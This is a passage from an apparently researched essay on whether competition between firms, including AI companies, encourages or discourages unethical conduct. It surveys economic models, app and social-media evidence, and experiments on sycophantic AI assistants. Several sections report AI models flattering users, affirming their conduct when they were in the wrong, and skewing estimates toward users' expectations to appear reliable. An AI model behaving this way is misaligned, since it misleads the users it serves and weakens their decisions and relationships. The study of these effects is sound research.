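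[p̂ − φ(a) − c(a)] × D(p̂) + α × total good done

Once the owner has found the best net price, a small change in it makes no difference to her payoff. This is the envelope argument. It means that she can choose the level of ethics while holding the net price, and therefore her sales, constant. Her best choice satisfies:

α × W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Each term is the effect, per customer, of slightly more ethical behavior: the left side is what it is worth to the owner, and the right side is what it costs her. Competition affects the owner only through the number of sales, which no longer appears, so it does not change this comparison. More competition makes customers quicker to leave a company that gives up flattery, but it also reduces the profit lost with each customer, and the two effects cancel exactly.

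The result implies that ethics depend on the values of the people involved. It does not imply that companies behave well, since an owner who cares only about profit will supply whatever flattery customers will pay for, with or without competition. The values of staff and investors matter too, because ethical behavior is cheaper when staff accept lower wages to work for a decent company and investors accept lower returns.

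It also requires an owner who weighs harm by the number of people affected. Some owners instead want to avoid doing wrong themselves, whatever the size of the business. Acting ethically costs these owners more money as sales grow. If new rivals take some of their customers, they have less money at stake and may behave better, but competition that lets them expand has the opposite effect.

### Prices that cannot fall

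In the flattery example, the owner kept her users by cutting the price. When prices are fixed and customers like the misconduct, Dewatripont and Tirole find that more competition does lower ethical standards.

Suppose the price is fixed and the owner earns $5 per user. If she has few rivals, giving up flattery might lose her 2% of her users, which costs 10 cents for each user she started with. If she has many close rivals, it might lose her 20%, which costs $1. An owner who values honesty at 50 cents per user would give up flattery only when she has few rivals. A higher fixed price gives her more reason to keep flattery, because she loses more profit with each user who leaves.

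Dewatripont and Tirole mention taxis, some doctors and apps as businesses whose prices someone else may set. Free chatbots have a similar problem, since a company can't easily charge less than nothing. It can raise usage limits or give free users a better model, which works much like a price cut, but the extra computing costs money, while a more flattering tone costs almost nothing. The finding that competition makes no difference therefore applies better to paid subscriptions than to free products.

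In the same model, nonprofits and businesses with unusually strong principles already charge only enough to break even. They can't sell below cost for long, so they can't offer customers a discount to make up for their principles and have to compromise on the principles instead. As competition intensifies, every company's behavior approaches that of the least ethical for-profit. This happens even if only one for-profit enters a market of nonprofits.

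Dewatripont and Tirole cite some supporting evidence from research on hospitals, which found that nonprofit hospitals facing more for-profit competition put more weight on financial results when setting managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them. The same could happen to Flourish, the wellness app that never put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye, if it had to compete for users who enjoy that kind of attention. Dewatripont and Tirole would protect such companies through their legal form, their boards and more transparency about their conduct, rather than by weakening competition in general.

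### What buyers can observe

Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, accept the mathematics of the paper they critique but think it proves less than that paper's title suggests. People often care about something without showing it when they shop. Ponthière and Stevens cite a German study in which some people said they were concerned about farm animals but would not pay more for better treatment. If purchases reflect only part of customers' concern, companies behave less ethically than their customers would like, even if competition does not affect this shortfall.

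Their numerical example shows that competition can force a principled company to lower its ethical standards even when customers prefer ethical behavior. One of two company owners cares only about profit and chooses an ethics level of 1, which is what customers will pay for. The other also values ethics for its own sake and chooses 1.75 until competition eliminates the company's profit. As the two products then become closer substitutes, its ethics level falls to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11. Customers in this example never reward bad behavior, but they won't pay for as much good behavior as the second owner wants to supply.

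Ponthière and Stevens contrast this with the view of the economist William Baumol, who thought it "a rather frightening proposition" that companies should pursue society's goals by themselves. He wanted democratic governments to set those goals. On that view, the company's retreat from 1.75 matters less than whether the law sets an adequate minimum for both companies.

In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) question the assumption that customers can tell how each company behaves. They suppose that customers know only the industry average, as when one carmaker's emissions scandal makes people distrust all carmakers. If there are n companies, a company that improves its own conduct pays the full cost but raises the average by only 1/n of the improvement. In the equation for the best level of ethics, customers' influence therefore shrinks from φ′ to φ′/n.

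The effect can be large. In Baland and Ferroni's example, if customers' concern has a strength of 2 and the owner's a strength of 1, a monopolist chooses an ethics level of 2.30. Two competitors each choose 1.41, and ten each choose 0.77. With an unlimited number of companies, the level falls to 0.62, which is what owners would choose if customers didn't care.

When customers like misconduct but see only the industry's average level of it, having more competitors instead improves behavior, because a company that behaves badly gets only a small share of the reward.

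Competition may be especially likely to lower ethical standards for AI products. A user notices her own assistant's warm praise in every reply, so the company that makes it gets the whole reward. She may learn about the harm of flattery only from a news story about chatbots in general, so a company that stops flattering its users gets only a fraction of the credit. Published tests that compare named products would give that company more of the credit.

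### Biases that cancel and biases that do not

Customers may also benefit from competition between companies that all want to mislead them, if the companies want to mislead them in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who must make a decision and can ask several AI providers for advice. Each provider also benefits from her decision, but the decision that is best for a provider may not be the best one for her. The providers commit to a way of advising her, and she then uses the advice as well as she can.

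Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to the user's interest:

| w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u | ≤ ε

Here u is the user's benefit from a decision, and U₁, U₂ and so on are the providers' benefits from the same decision. The weights w are non-negative and add up to one, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error allowed. The condition must hold for every decision the user could make and every state of the world. Geometrically, the user's interest must lie in or near the space spanned by the providers' interests, but no single provider needs to share it.

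In one version of the model, the user compares the providers and picks the one whose advice will serve her best. Collina and colleagues prove that, whenever no provider can gain by changing its approach, she does almost as well as she would with a perfectly honest adviser, losing at most 2ε.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the user is doing much worse than she would with perfectly honest advice. Any provider could then win her over by offering such advice, and she would make the same decisions whichever provider did so. If no provider wants to make this offer, each must benefit at least as much now as it would if she received honest advice. The same must be true of a weighted average of their benefits. But that average is nearly the same as the user's own benefit, so she can't be doing much worse than she would with honest advice.

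Two invented cases, each with two providers, show what this condition allows and rules out. In the first, a doctor is choosing between drug X and drug Y for a patient who would do better on Y. Provider 1 gains 3 points if she prescribes X and loses 3 if she prescribes Y, and the reverse is true for provider 2. Otherwise, both providers want what is best for the patient. In the second case, a user is deciding whether to stay in a chat that has nothing more to offer her, and each provider gains 6 points if she stays.

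| Decision | Benefit to patient or user | Benefit to provider 1 | Benefit to provider 2 | Providers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe X | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Prescribe Y | 10 | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Stay in the chat | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Leave the chat | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Provider 1 wants the doctor to prescribe X even when the patient doesn't need it, while provider 2 gains by telling the doctor the truth. Their roles reverse when the patient needs X. The biases cancel, so the average of the two providers' interests matches the patient's benefit exactly.

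In the chat example, both providers prefer that the user stay. Suppose long chats are usually worthwhile, so she stays unless someone tells her that this one isn't. A provider's benefit would fall from 12 to 10 if it told her, so neither does. Adding ten more providers with the same interest would not help her. If every provider is biased toward longer sessions, any weighted average of their preferences is too.

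A provider with the opposite bias would help. Suppose a third company charges a flat monthly fee and loses 2 points when the user stays, because of the extra computing cost. It therefore gains by telling her that she may as well leave. A weighted average of three quarters this company and one quarter one of the others has no bias (¾ × −2 + ¼ × 6 = 0). How companies charge could therefore matter more than how many there are.

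The model leaves out some of the competition between real companies. Its providers care what the user decides but not whose product she uses. A real company earns nothing from a long session on a rival's app, so it has an extra reason to win her over with better treatment, even if every company in the market likes long sessions. On the other hand, Collina and colleagues assume that she can work out which provider serves her best, and a user who mistakes flattery for good judgment would pick the wrong one.

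Collina and colleagues also tested whether a combination of AI models matches a target set of judgments better than any single model. They had one language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios under each of 100 differently worded prompts. The best weighted combination of these ratings had about half the error of the best single prompt. For movie ratings, the error fell by more than 70%, although a simple average did worse than the best single prompt. These tests show that the errors from differently worded prompts partly cancel out, but they cannot show whether companies' commercial interests also cancel out.

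A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users who want different things. It finds that competition can protect each of them if providers can treat each user differently, as a chatbot with accounts and memory can. If every provider must offer everyone the same model, this protection can disappear. In the paper's example, two providers serve two users who would both benefit from the same information. Each provider mildly wants one user to have it, but more strongly wants to keep it from the other. Since neither provider can tell one user without telling both, they withhold it from both users. Personalization solves this problem, provided that users can still judge the advice they get.

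### Emissions tests and laboratory experiments

The clearest field evidence comes from vehicle emissions tests. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the harm from a lenient test falls mostly on other people, who breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Where prices were restricted, new facilities used illegal leniency to establish themselves.

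This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction for fixed prices well, since a testing station that cannot lower its price can still attract customers by making it easier to pass. The comparison between areas isn't an experiment, and areas with many stations may differ in other ways, but stations do lose customers they fail, which suggests that the pressure is real. Similarly, new AI companies cannot attract users with a lower price when the established assistants are free. The evidence that competition inflated credit ratings is weaker, as the dispute over Fitch showed.

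Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results. Dewatripont and Tirole cite one by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in which sellers set a price and chose between a cheap product that harmed a third party and a more expensive one that didn't. Stronger competition did not make participants care less about the third party. In another, by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), people could give up €10 to save a mouse. Many more people kept the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight members of a group gave it up. Unlike the sellers, these people could not adjust a price to cover the cost of behaving well. The mouse result also supports the replacement logic, because people were less willing to give up the money when others could make their sacrifice pointless.

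*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested how far such results depend on the experiment's design. Research teams submitted 95 designs for testing whether competition affects moral behavior. The organizers chose 45 at random and ran them with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behavior less moral by about 0.09 standard deviations, a very small effect. If you picked at random one participant who faced competition and one who didn't, the one who faced competition would behave less morally about 52% of the time.

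The true effects varied widely around this average, differing between designs by about 1.6 times the typical standard error, or roughly 0.16 standard deviations given the number of participants in each. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would make people behave more morally in about three out of ten designs. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of competition in general.

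These experiments also measure only how competition changes people's conduct, and leave out market selection.

### What decides the direction

Competition can raise or lower ethical standards, depending largely on whether buyers see the harm, who bears it, and whether companies share the same bias. The predicted effect therefore differs from one kind of AI conduct to another.

| Conduct | Who bears the harm | Does the user see it? | Do rivals share the bias? | Likely effect of competition |
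|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing photographs of strangers | Other people | Often, but may not care | Only some | Encourages it unless outsiders intervene |
| Role-played restraint at a goodbye | The user | Yes | Many want longer sessions | Discourages it |
| Recommending a sponsor's product | The user | Rarely | No, sponsors differ | Discourages it if users compare advice |
| Teasers that prolong a chat | The user | Partly | Companies that profit from time spent do | Encourages it where those companies dominate |

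Letting customers see the harm does little good when it falls on other people, as with the emissions tests. For the image tool, more transparency might even help the worst company find customers.

Opposite biases in competing products help users only if they compare the products before they act. Someone who asks a single assistant which medicine to buy gets no protection from a rival assistant with a different sponsor.

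It is harder to say whether competition encourages flattery. Flattery mostly harms the user, who often doesn't recognize the harm, and any company that wants to be liked has some reason to flatter. But a company that charges for accurate work also has a reason not to, because the mistakes may eventually hurt its customers. Which reason is stronger depends on how much users enjoy flattery and whether they still choose it after seeing how it harms them.

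## What app stores and social media reward

Mobile apps and social media resemble AI products more closely than emissions tests do. Most are free, and their makers can change them overnight and measure nearly everything users do. Researchers have counted the manipulative designs in these products and, in a few cases, tested whether users reward bad behavior or leave because of it.

### How common dark patterns are

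For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that visited 11,286 English-language shopping sites, added products to the cart, went on toward the checkout and saved the text along the way. They searched this text for dark patterns and found 1,818 examples on 1,254 of the sites (about 11%).

Low-stock warnings were the most common type, with 632 examples, followed by countdown timers, with 393. The program went back to the sites with timers every four hours for five days and found that 157 of the timers were fake, because either the clock restarted or the offer was still available after time ran out. One clothing site showed messages about purchases by invented people in invented places. The true rate of dark patterns is probably well above 11%, because the program read only text, looked at a few pages per site and never bought anything.

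*UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them* (Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues, 2020) reports a far higher figure for mobile apps, with at least one dark pattern in 95% of the apps studied and an average of 7.4 per app. The researchers chose 240 free apps trending in the United States, 30 from each of eight categories in Google's app store, and recorded ten minutes of use for each. Two researchers then reviewed the recordings.

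Much of the gap between 11% and 95% comes from how the researchers counted. Di Geronimo and colleagues included any design that seemed to benefit the app rather than the user, such as a pop-up asking for a rating or notifications switched on by default. Someone who considers those merely annoying would get a much lower number.

Users often miss these designs. Di Geronimo and colleagues showed 589 people short videos of apps in use and asked whether they had seen anything malicious. For apps that contained a dark pattern, 55% of the answers were "no" and another 20% were "not sure". Only 14% of people flagged an online shop that added insurance to the cart by default, the lowest rate in the test, although this was the only design that directly added to the customer's bill.

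### Why prevalence does not explain success

The 95% figure doesn't show that dark patterns make apps popular, because the sample contains only popular apps. If 95% of unpopular apps also have dark patterns, then having them makes no difference to an app's chances of becoming popular, and a study of 240 trending apps would still find them in about 228.

Mathur and colleagues did compare sites of different sizes, and found dark patterns more often on the popular ones. That is better evidence, but the sites may have become popular before they adopted dark patterns. A large shop has more money for marketing software and more staff to test page designs.

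Shops can also buy dark patterns ready-made. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 vendors whose software displays messages about other customers' purchases, and found their code on 1,066 of the shopping sites. One vendor had a page titled "Fake it till you make it" that advertised its ability to create fake orders. A shop can copy a successful rival's trick by installing a plugin, which makes the imitation that Alchian described very easy.

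Some of these tricks work in the short run. Di Geronimo and colleagues describe an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, who offered people a paid data protection plan. When the choice was plain, 11% accepted, compared with 26% when the screen recommended accepting and hid the way to refuse behind "Other options". In a more aggressive version, which made people who tried to decline read about identity theft and wait ten seconds, 42% accepted.

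A company that counts only sign-ups would choose the aggressive version. But that version annoyed people much more than the mild one, so a company that needs to keep its customers may do better with mild pressure. The companion app experiments had a similar result. The teaser kept people chatting without making them want to quit the app, while role-played restraint drove them away.

### Less competition, more data collection

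Privacy is a better test of what markets reward, because data collection leaves a record. An Android app must request permission from the operating system before it can read the user's contacts or location, and researchers can count these requests.

Kesler, Kummer and Schulte's *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets* (2020) covers almost every app in Google's store, about 1.5 million, recorded each quarter from October 2015 to January 2018. It uses Google's lists of similar apps to divide the store into several thousand small markets, and counts how many of 25 privacy-sensitive permissions each app requested. Apps with a larger share of their market requested more permissions, and so did apps in markets that a few products dominated, but this pattern held only for free apps.

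This may be because collecting more data helps an app grow. An app that already dominates its market may also be able to demand more data because its users have nowhere else to go.

A change in Google's app store helps separate these explanations. In July 2016, Google announced eight new categories and moved existing apps into them, which made close rivals easier to find. Market concentration fell among the affected apps, and they began requesting fewer sensitive permissions. That suggests that competition reduces data collection.

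In *Competition and Privacy*, Wang (2026) studied a case where competition fell instead. Many people in China used virtual private networks (VPNs) to reach foreign apps that the government had blocked. In January 2017 the government restricted VPNs, and within about a year the 49 most popular ones had disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store. So Chinese news and chat apps lost foreign competitors, while banking and weather apps, which had no important blocked rivals, did not.

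Wang compared the two groups, about 2,800 apps in total, from 2016 to the start of 2020. To make the comparison fair, he gave more weight to unaffected apps whose earlier trend matched that of the affected apps. Apps that lost competitors increased their permission requests by 3.05% relative to the others, or roughly one extra permission for an app that had requested 30. The increase was 5.44% in categories where at least two blocked foreign apps had been popular, and Wang found no clear increase in categories where none had been.

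The Chinese government was tightening its control of the internet in other ways at the time, which could have affected news and chat apps more than weather apps, but it is hard to see why that would raise permission requests mainly where foreign rivals had been strong. Wang found that the apps had not become substantially more complex, so new functions do not explain the extra requests. He concludes that companies had less to fear from users switching, so they had more reason to collect data that helped them hold users' attention and make money from it.

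Both results count against the idea that competition generally pushes products toward worse behavior. They fit the theory in the previous section, that the effect depends on whether customers like the conduct. Few people want an app to read their contacts, so an app that does this less has an advantage if rivals are readily available. But the effect in China was small, and permission requests measure what an app could do with someone's data, not whether it caused harm. Wang also cites earlier research in which larger companies collected less sensitive data than smaller ones, so a company's size alone is a poor guide to its behavior.

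Android granted most app permissions without telling users, so it is a little puzzling that users could penalize apps over them. Perhaps people noticed the results, such as more notifications and advertisements, and left for that reason.

### What users did when they could see

In December 2020, Apple began requiring each app to have a standard privacy label, which gave iPhone users more direct information about what data the app collects and why. Until then, data collection was almost entirely a "shrouded attribute", a product feature hidden from buyers.

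*The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) examined the privacy labels of 10,000 leading apps. About 80% of the data items these apps collected were unrelated to making the app work, and 60% of the apps collected data to track people across other companies' products. The apps that collected more data had larger market shares and higher user ratings. This would suggest that users did not mind the collection, but only if popularity is a sign of approval.

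Bian and colleagues compared each iPhone app with its Android version, which had no privacy label. After an app's label appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14% relative to the Android version, and revenue from subscriptions and purchases fell by 15%. The effect was 2.2 times as large for apps that tracked users as for those that did not. The quarter of apps that collected the least data had no statistically significant drop in downloads. Popular, mature apps lost less than others, probably because they are harder to replace.

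In comments on the paper, the economist Ginger Zhe Jin (2023) raised two doubts about the size of the effect. Companies did not have to publish a label until they next updated the app, so those with more to hide could delay. In April 2021, during the study's data collection, Apple also began requiring apps to ask users for permission to track them, and that prompt may have caused some of the fall in downloads and revenue.

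Jin also asked why companies hardly changed their labels if users reacted so strongly. The data may have been worth more to the companies than the downloads they lost. Kummer and Schulte (2018), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, studied 300,000 apps and found that developers charge lower prices in return for more access to personal information. A company that gave up the data would have to charge more or earn less.

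Later evidence suggests that neither the labels nor the prompt led the industry to collect less data. PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds* describes a new paper by Kesler, who followed 580,000 apps for four years after Apple introduced the prompt. Few switched to charging for downloads, and data collection went up. So users may punish a company for conduct they can see, but that conduct can still spread if it is profitable enough.

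### Toxic posts and time spent

On social media, some harmful content holds people's attention even when they say they dislike it. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this without the platforms' help. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that could hide posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the first two weeks, the extension only monitored activity. For the next six weeks, it hid all toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of participants. A post or comment counted as toxic if an algorithm predicted that at least three in ten readers would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

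The extension hid about 7% of what these people would have seen. Their overall engagement, which combines time, clicks, posts and advertisements seen, fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was larger on Facebook, where they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22%, on 38 other websites where the extension did nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

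This is fairly direct evidence that a platform that hides toxic posts can lose users' time to its rivals. If the rivals keep their toxic posts, the average minute on social media becomes slightly more toxic than if users had not moved. This is market selection, which can happen without any decision by the rivals.

The experiment is limited evidence of what would happen if a whole company hid such posts. Participants did not know when the hiding began, so the experiment could not test whether a reputation for being pleasant attracts users. Hiding any posts might also reduce use, because it disrupts a feed tuned for engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues answer this second concern by citing a Facebook experiment in which people who saw less content from like-minded sources spent just as much time on the platform.

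The participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. A platform that cleans up its feed therefore also makes its users less toxic elsewhere, without earning anything from that effect.

Platforms add to the problem when they choose posts by predicted engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares this kind of ranking on Twitter with users' stated preferences and links the ranking to the amplification of divisive posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite research on the 2020 American election, which similarly found that Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms increased engagement and exposure to uncivil content.

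A platform may be able to reduce toxicity without making itself less enjoyable. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment with three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Over two months and roughly 20 million posts, the third feed cut exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is consistent with the browser experiment, because people can enjoy a site just as much while spending less time on it. But a company that sells advertisements by the thousand views has a reason to care more about how long people stay than how much they enjoy the site.

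### Why people use things they do not want

People who spend less time on a cleaner Facebook aren't necessarily worse off, even though economists often treat choices as evidence of preferences. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of a user who hates coming across toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments underneath. More toxic posts would raise her use and make her worse off.

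They tested this idea with 4,120 people in an online survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future. There was some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that hateful posts made them worse off. They wanted no more for a post with swearing than for a milder version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. A rule against "toxic" content therefore covers some posts that people would be happy to keep.

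Weak self-control is another reason that use can exceed what people want. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). They paid some participants for a limited period to use social media less, and let some set limits on their own future screen time. The payment of $2.50 per hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, and use remained lower after the payment ended, which suggests that social media is a habit. The limits also cut use substantially, though people who already used their phones as much as they wanted would have had no reason to respond to them.

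Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends an hour a day on social media, that is about 19 minutes. She would choose to spend the other 41 minutes anyway, so it would be wrong to dismiss all heavy use as addiction.

But companies judge a change by the minutes it adds, and the share may be quite different for those minutes. Suppose a platform starts playing the next video automatically, and average use rises from 60 to 65 minutes. All five extra minutes could come from people who meant to stop, even if most of the original 60 did not. The new version would still count as a success in an A/B test that measures only time. Allcott and colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form, so we can't rely on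 them to choose the less tempting product in advance.

Even someone with perfect self-control can end up using a product she wishes did not exist. Imagine a student whose friends are all on Instagram. She would be $20 a month better off if nobody had it, but $50 a month worse off if she alone quit, because she would miss so much, so she stays. An economist who asks how much she would need to be paid to leave would record a benefit of $50 a month. If the economist asked what she would pay to abolish Instagram for everyone, she would say $20.

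Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked college students questions of this kind about TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. By the standard measure, the platforms made students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm a platform does to people who are not on it, the effect was negative, and many active users preferred a world without the platform. Users put little pressure on such a product to behave better, because a more considerate rival would have to win over a user and her friends at the same time.

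### How assistants differ from social media

The collective trap should be weaker for AI assistants. Instagram is useful because other people are on it, whereas Claude answers a question equally well whichever assistant the user's friends prefer. A similar trap can arise around AI as a whole. A student might wish that nobody used AI to write essays, yet feel unable to be the only one who doesn't. But that pressure to use AI does not favor a manipulative assistant over an honest one.

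Switching also looks easier. ChatGPT has lost market share quickly, although some of the loss comes from new users choosing other products rather than existing users leaving. If Wang is right that switching restrains apps, it should restrain assistants too, at least from behavior that users notice and dislike. Switching may get harder as assistants learn more about their users and connect to their email and calendars, because users will give up more by leaving.

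Many people use assistants for work they can check. If a program crashes or a column of figures does not add up, the user finds out quickly, and praise from the assistant will not make up for it. Long sessions may mean enjoyment when people are scrolling through videos, but someone on her twelfth attempt to get a spreadsheet formula is probably fed up. A company that treated those extra messages as engagement would be rewarding its assistant for failing to solve the problem.

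Other requests have no such test. A user who asks whether to leave her husband, or whether her novel is good, may not learn for years whether the answer was sound, if she ever does. The social media evidence applies much better to these conversations, and flattery could win users the way toxic posts hold readers.

Companion apps are even closer to social media. Users have no task to finish, and most of what the apps offer is time with a character, so the findings about habit and self-control apply with little adjustment. Users don't need their friends to join, but leaving can still be hard. Switching subscriptions is easy, but a user who moves to a rival app may lose the character and its memory of her.

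## Whether users prefer a more flattering assistant

Flattery helps an assistant compete only if it brings people back. The results of two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it does. In one, people trusted a flattering AI model more and were more willing to use it again. In the other, an assistant that flattered more than usual did slightly worse.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done or plan to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For ordinary requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points because the paper labels each model's result as a difference from 39%. The researchers also tested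 the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how users respond. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a model that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the model with similar questions. Across the experiments, endorsement raised trust by 6% to 9%.

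In another of the experiments, 804 people read replies in either a warm or a machine-like style. Unlike flattery, the style made no significant difference to whether they would return. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair".

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, but their comparison shows only that a company would probably lose some users if it made its assistant openly critical of their conduct. In the live chats, the flattering model approved of users about as often as leading products already do, and the alternative disapproved of them. The experiments had no neutral version, and the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments also didn't test whether a company would gain users by flattering them more than products do now.

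### Decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested that further step in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to split money between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions could affect their pay. For each one, participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after a chat of about three minutes with an assistant designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after a chat with a version instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

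The ordinary version was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone, which closed about a fifth of the gap between them. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the assistant to push people further apart. The most likely explanation is that the assistant told people things they had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, people's answers became more accurate.

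In the more flattering version, 77% of the arguments supported the user, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as if they had never chatted. Users did not prefer this version. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again (about 65% did so overall). All three differences are tiny, and the last could easily be chance (p < 0.10).

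A better model mattered more than flattery. Participants who talked to GPT-5.2 were over 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again than those who talked to the older GPT-4o. For decisions like these, a company that wants users to return would do better to improve the model than to add flattery.

### How both results can hold

Cheng and colleagues compared disapproval with roughly the approval that products already give, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary product with an exaggeratedly flattering one. Both results would follow if people enjoy some flattery but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of flattery they like best.

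In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 500 people to briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled assistants: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

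| Study | Subject | Less flattering version | More flattering version | Which did users prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quarrels | Disapproves of the user's conduct | Approves about as often as existing products | More flattering |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Neutral, or challenges the user | Actively affirms the user | More flattering, by a small majority |
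| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, mostly with money at stake | Resembles ChatGPT | Builds confidence in the user's leaning | Less flattering, very slightly |

Users' preference for flattery probably also depends on the subject of the conversation. Someone who could earn $3 for estimating a probability correctly has a reason to want correction, but nobody checks her account of an argument with her sister. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral decisions and found that people converged in these as they did in the others. But giving part of $3 to a stranger has little to do with what kind of friend or daughter someone is, and the researchers accept that flattery may have stronger effects on matters closer to people's identity. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations that found sycophancy most often in relationship advice.

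The 45% who chose a neutral or challenging assistant are also potential customers, so the market could split in two, as the market for financial advisers seems to have. The people who most enjoy approval would then use the assistants least likely to question them.

### Whether assistants are becoming more flattering

If competition kept pushing flattery upward, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

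The share of supporting arguments has fallen by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year since 2024. The reported p-value of 0.766 implies a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points, so the share could be rising slowly, by a point a year, but not steeply. For comparison, the exaggerated version in the experiment was about 15 points above the ordinary one.

This is good evidence that competition isn't making assistants ever more flattering, but it doesn't rule out some market pressure. Competition may have raised flattery to the level users like and no further, which would also produce a flat line. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that flattery might stay there because a company that went well below that level would risk losing users who want approval.

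The comparison also counts each model once, regardless of how many people use it, so it cannot detect market selection, such as users moving to more flattering models. Standard opening messages about savings or lotteries also don't show how an assistant behaves once it has a memory of the user that includes personal matters such as their marriage.

Assistants might become sycophantic even in a market where nobody enjoys flattery. In Cheng and Reshidi (2026), *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, a company advertises its model's success on difficult tests, but a user asking about home repairs does not know how reliable the model is on that subject. The company wants the model to look as reliable on home repairs as advertised.

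Suppose a user expects a new roof to cost $20,000. A highly reliable model has strong evidence and might estimate $28,000. A less reliable model should give more weight to the user's expectation, so its honest estimate is only $24,000. If the user checks every answer equally often, the less reliable model's best policy is to give an estimate above $24,000 so that it appears more reliable.

But people often accept an answer they expected and look up one that surprises them. Checking hurts the weaker model because its answers tend to be further from the truth. If surprising answers attract enough extra checking, the company's best strategy is to move some estimates back toward $20,000, which produces sycophancy that no user asked for. The analysis assumes these checking habits, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also implies that even a user who is indifferent to praise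 can encourage sycophancy by checking only the answers she dislikes.

### Three weeks of flattery

If people tired of flattery, any advantage it gave a product would fade. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake.

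People with the flattering assistant showed little sign of boredom. They felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster. They also found the conversations more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family.

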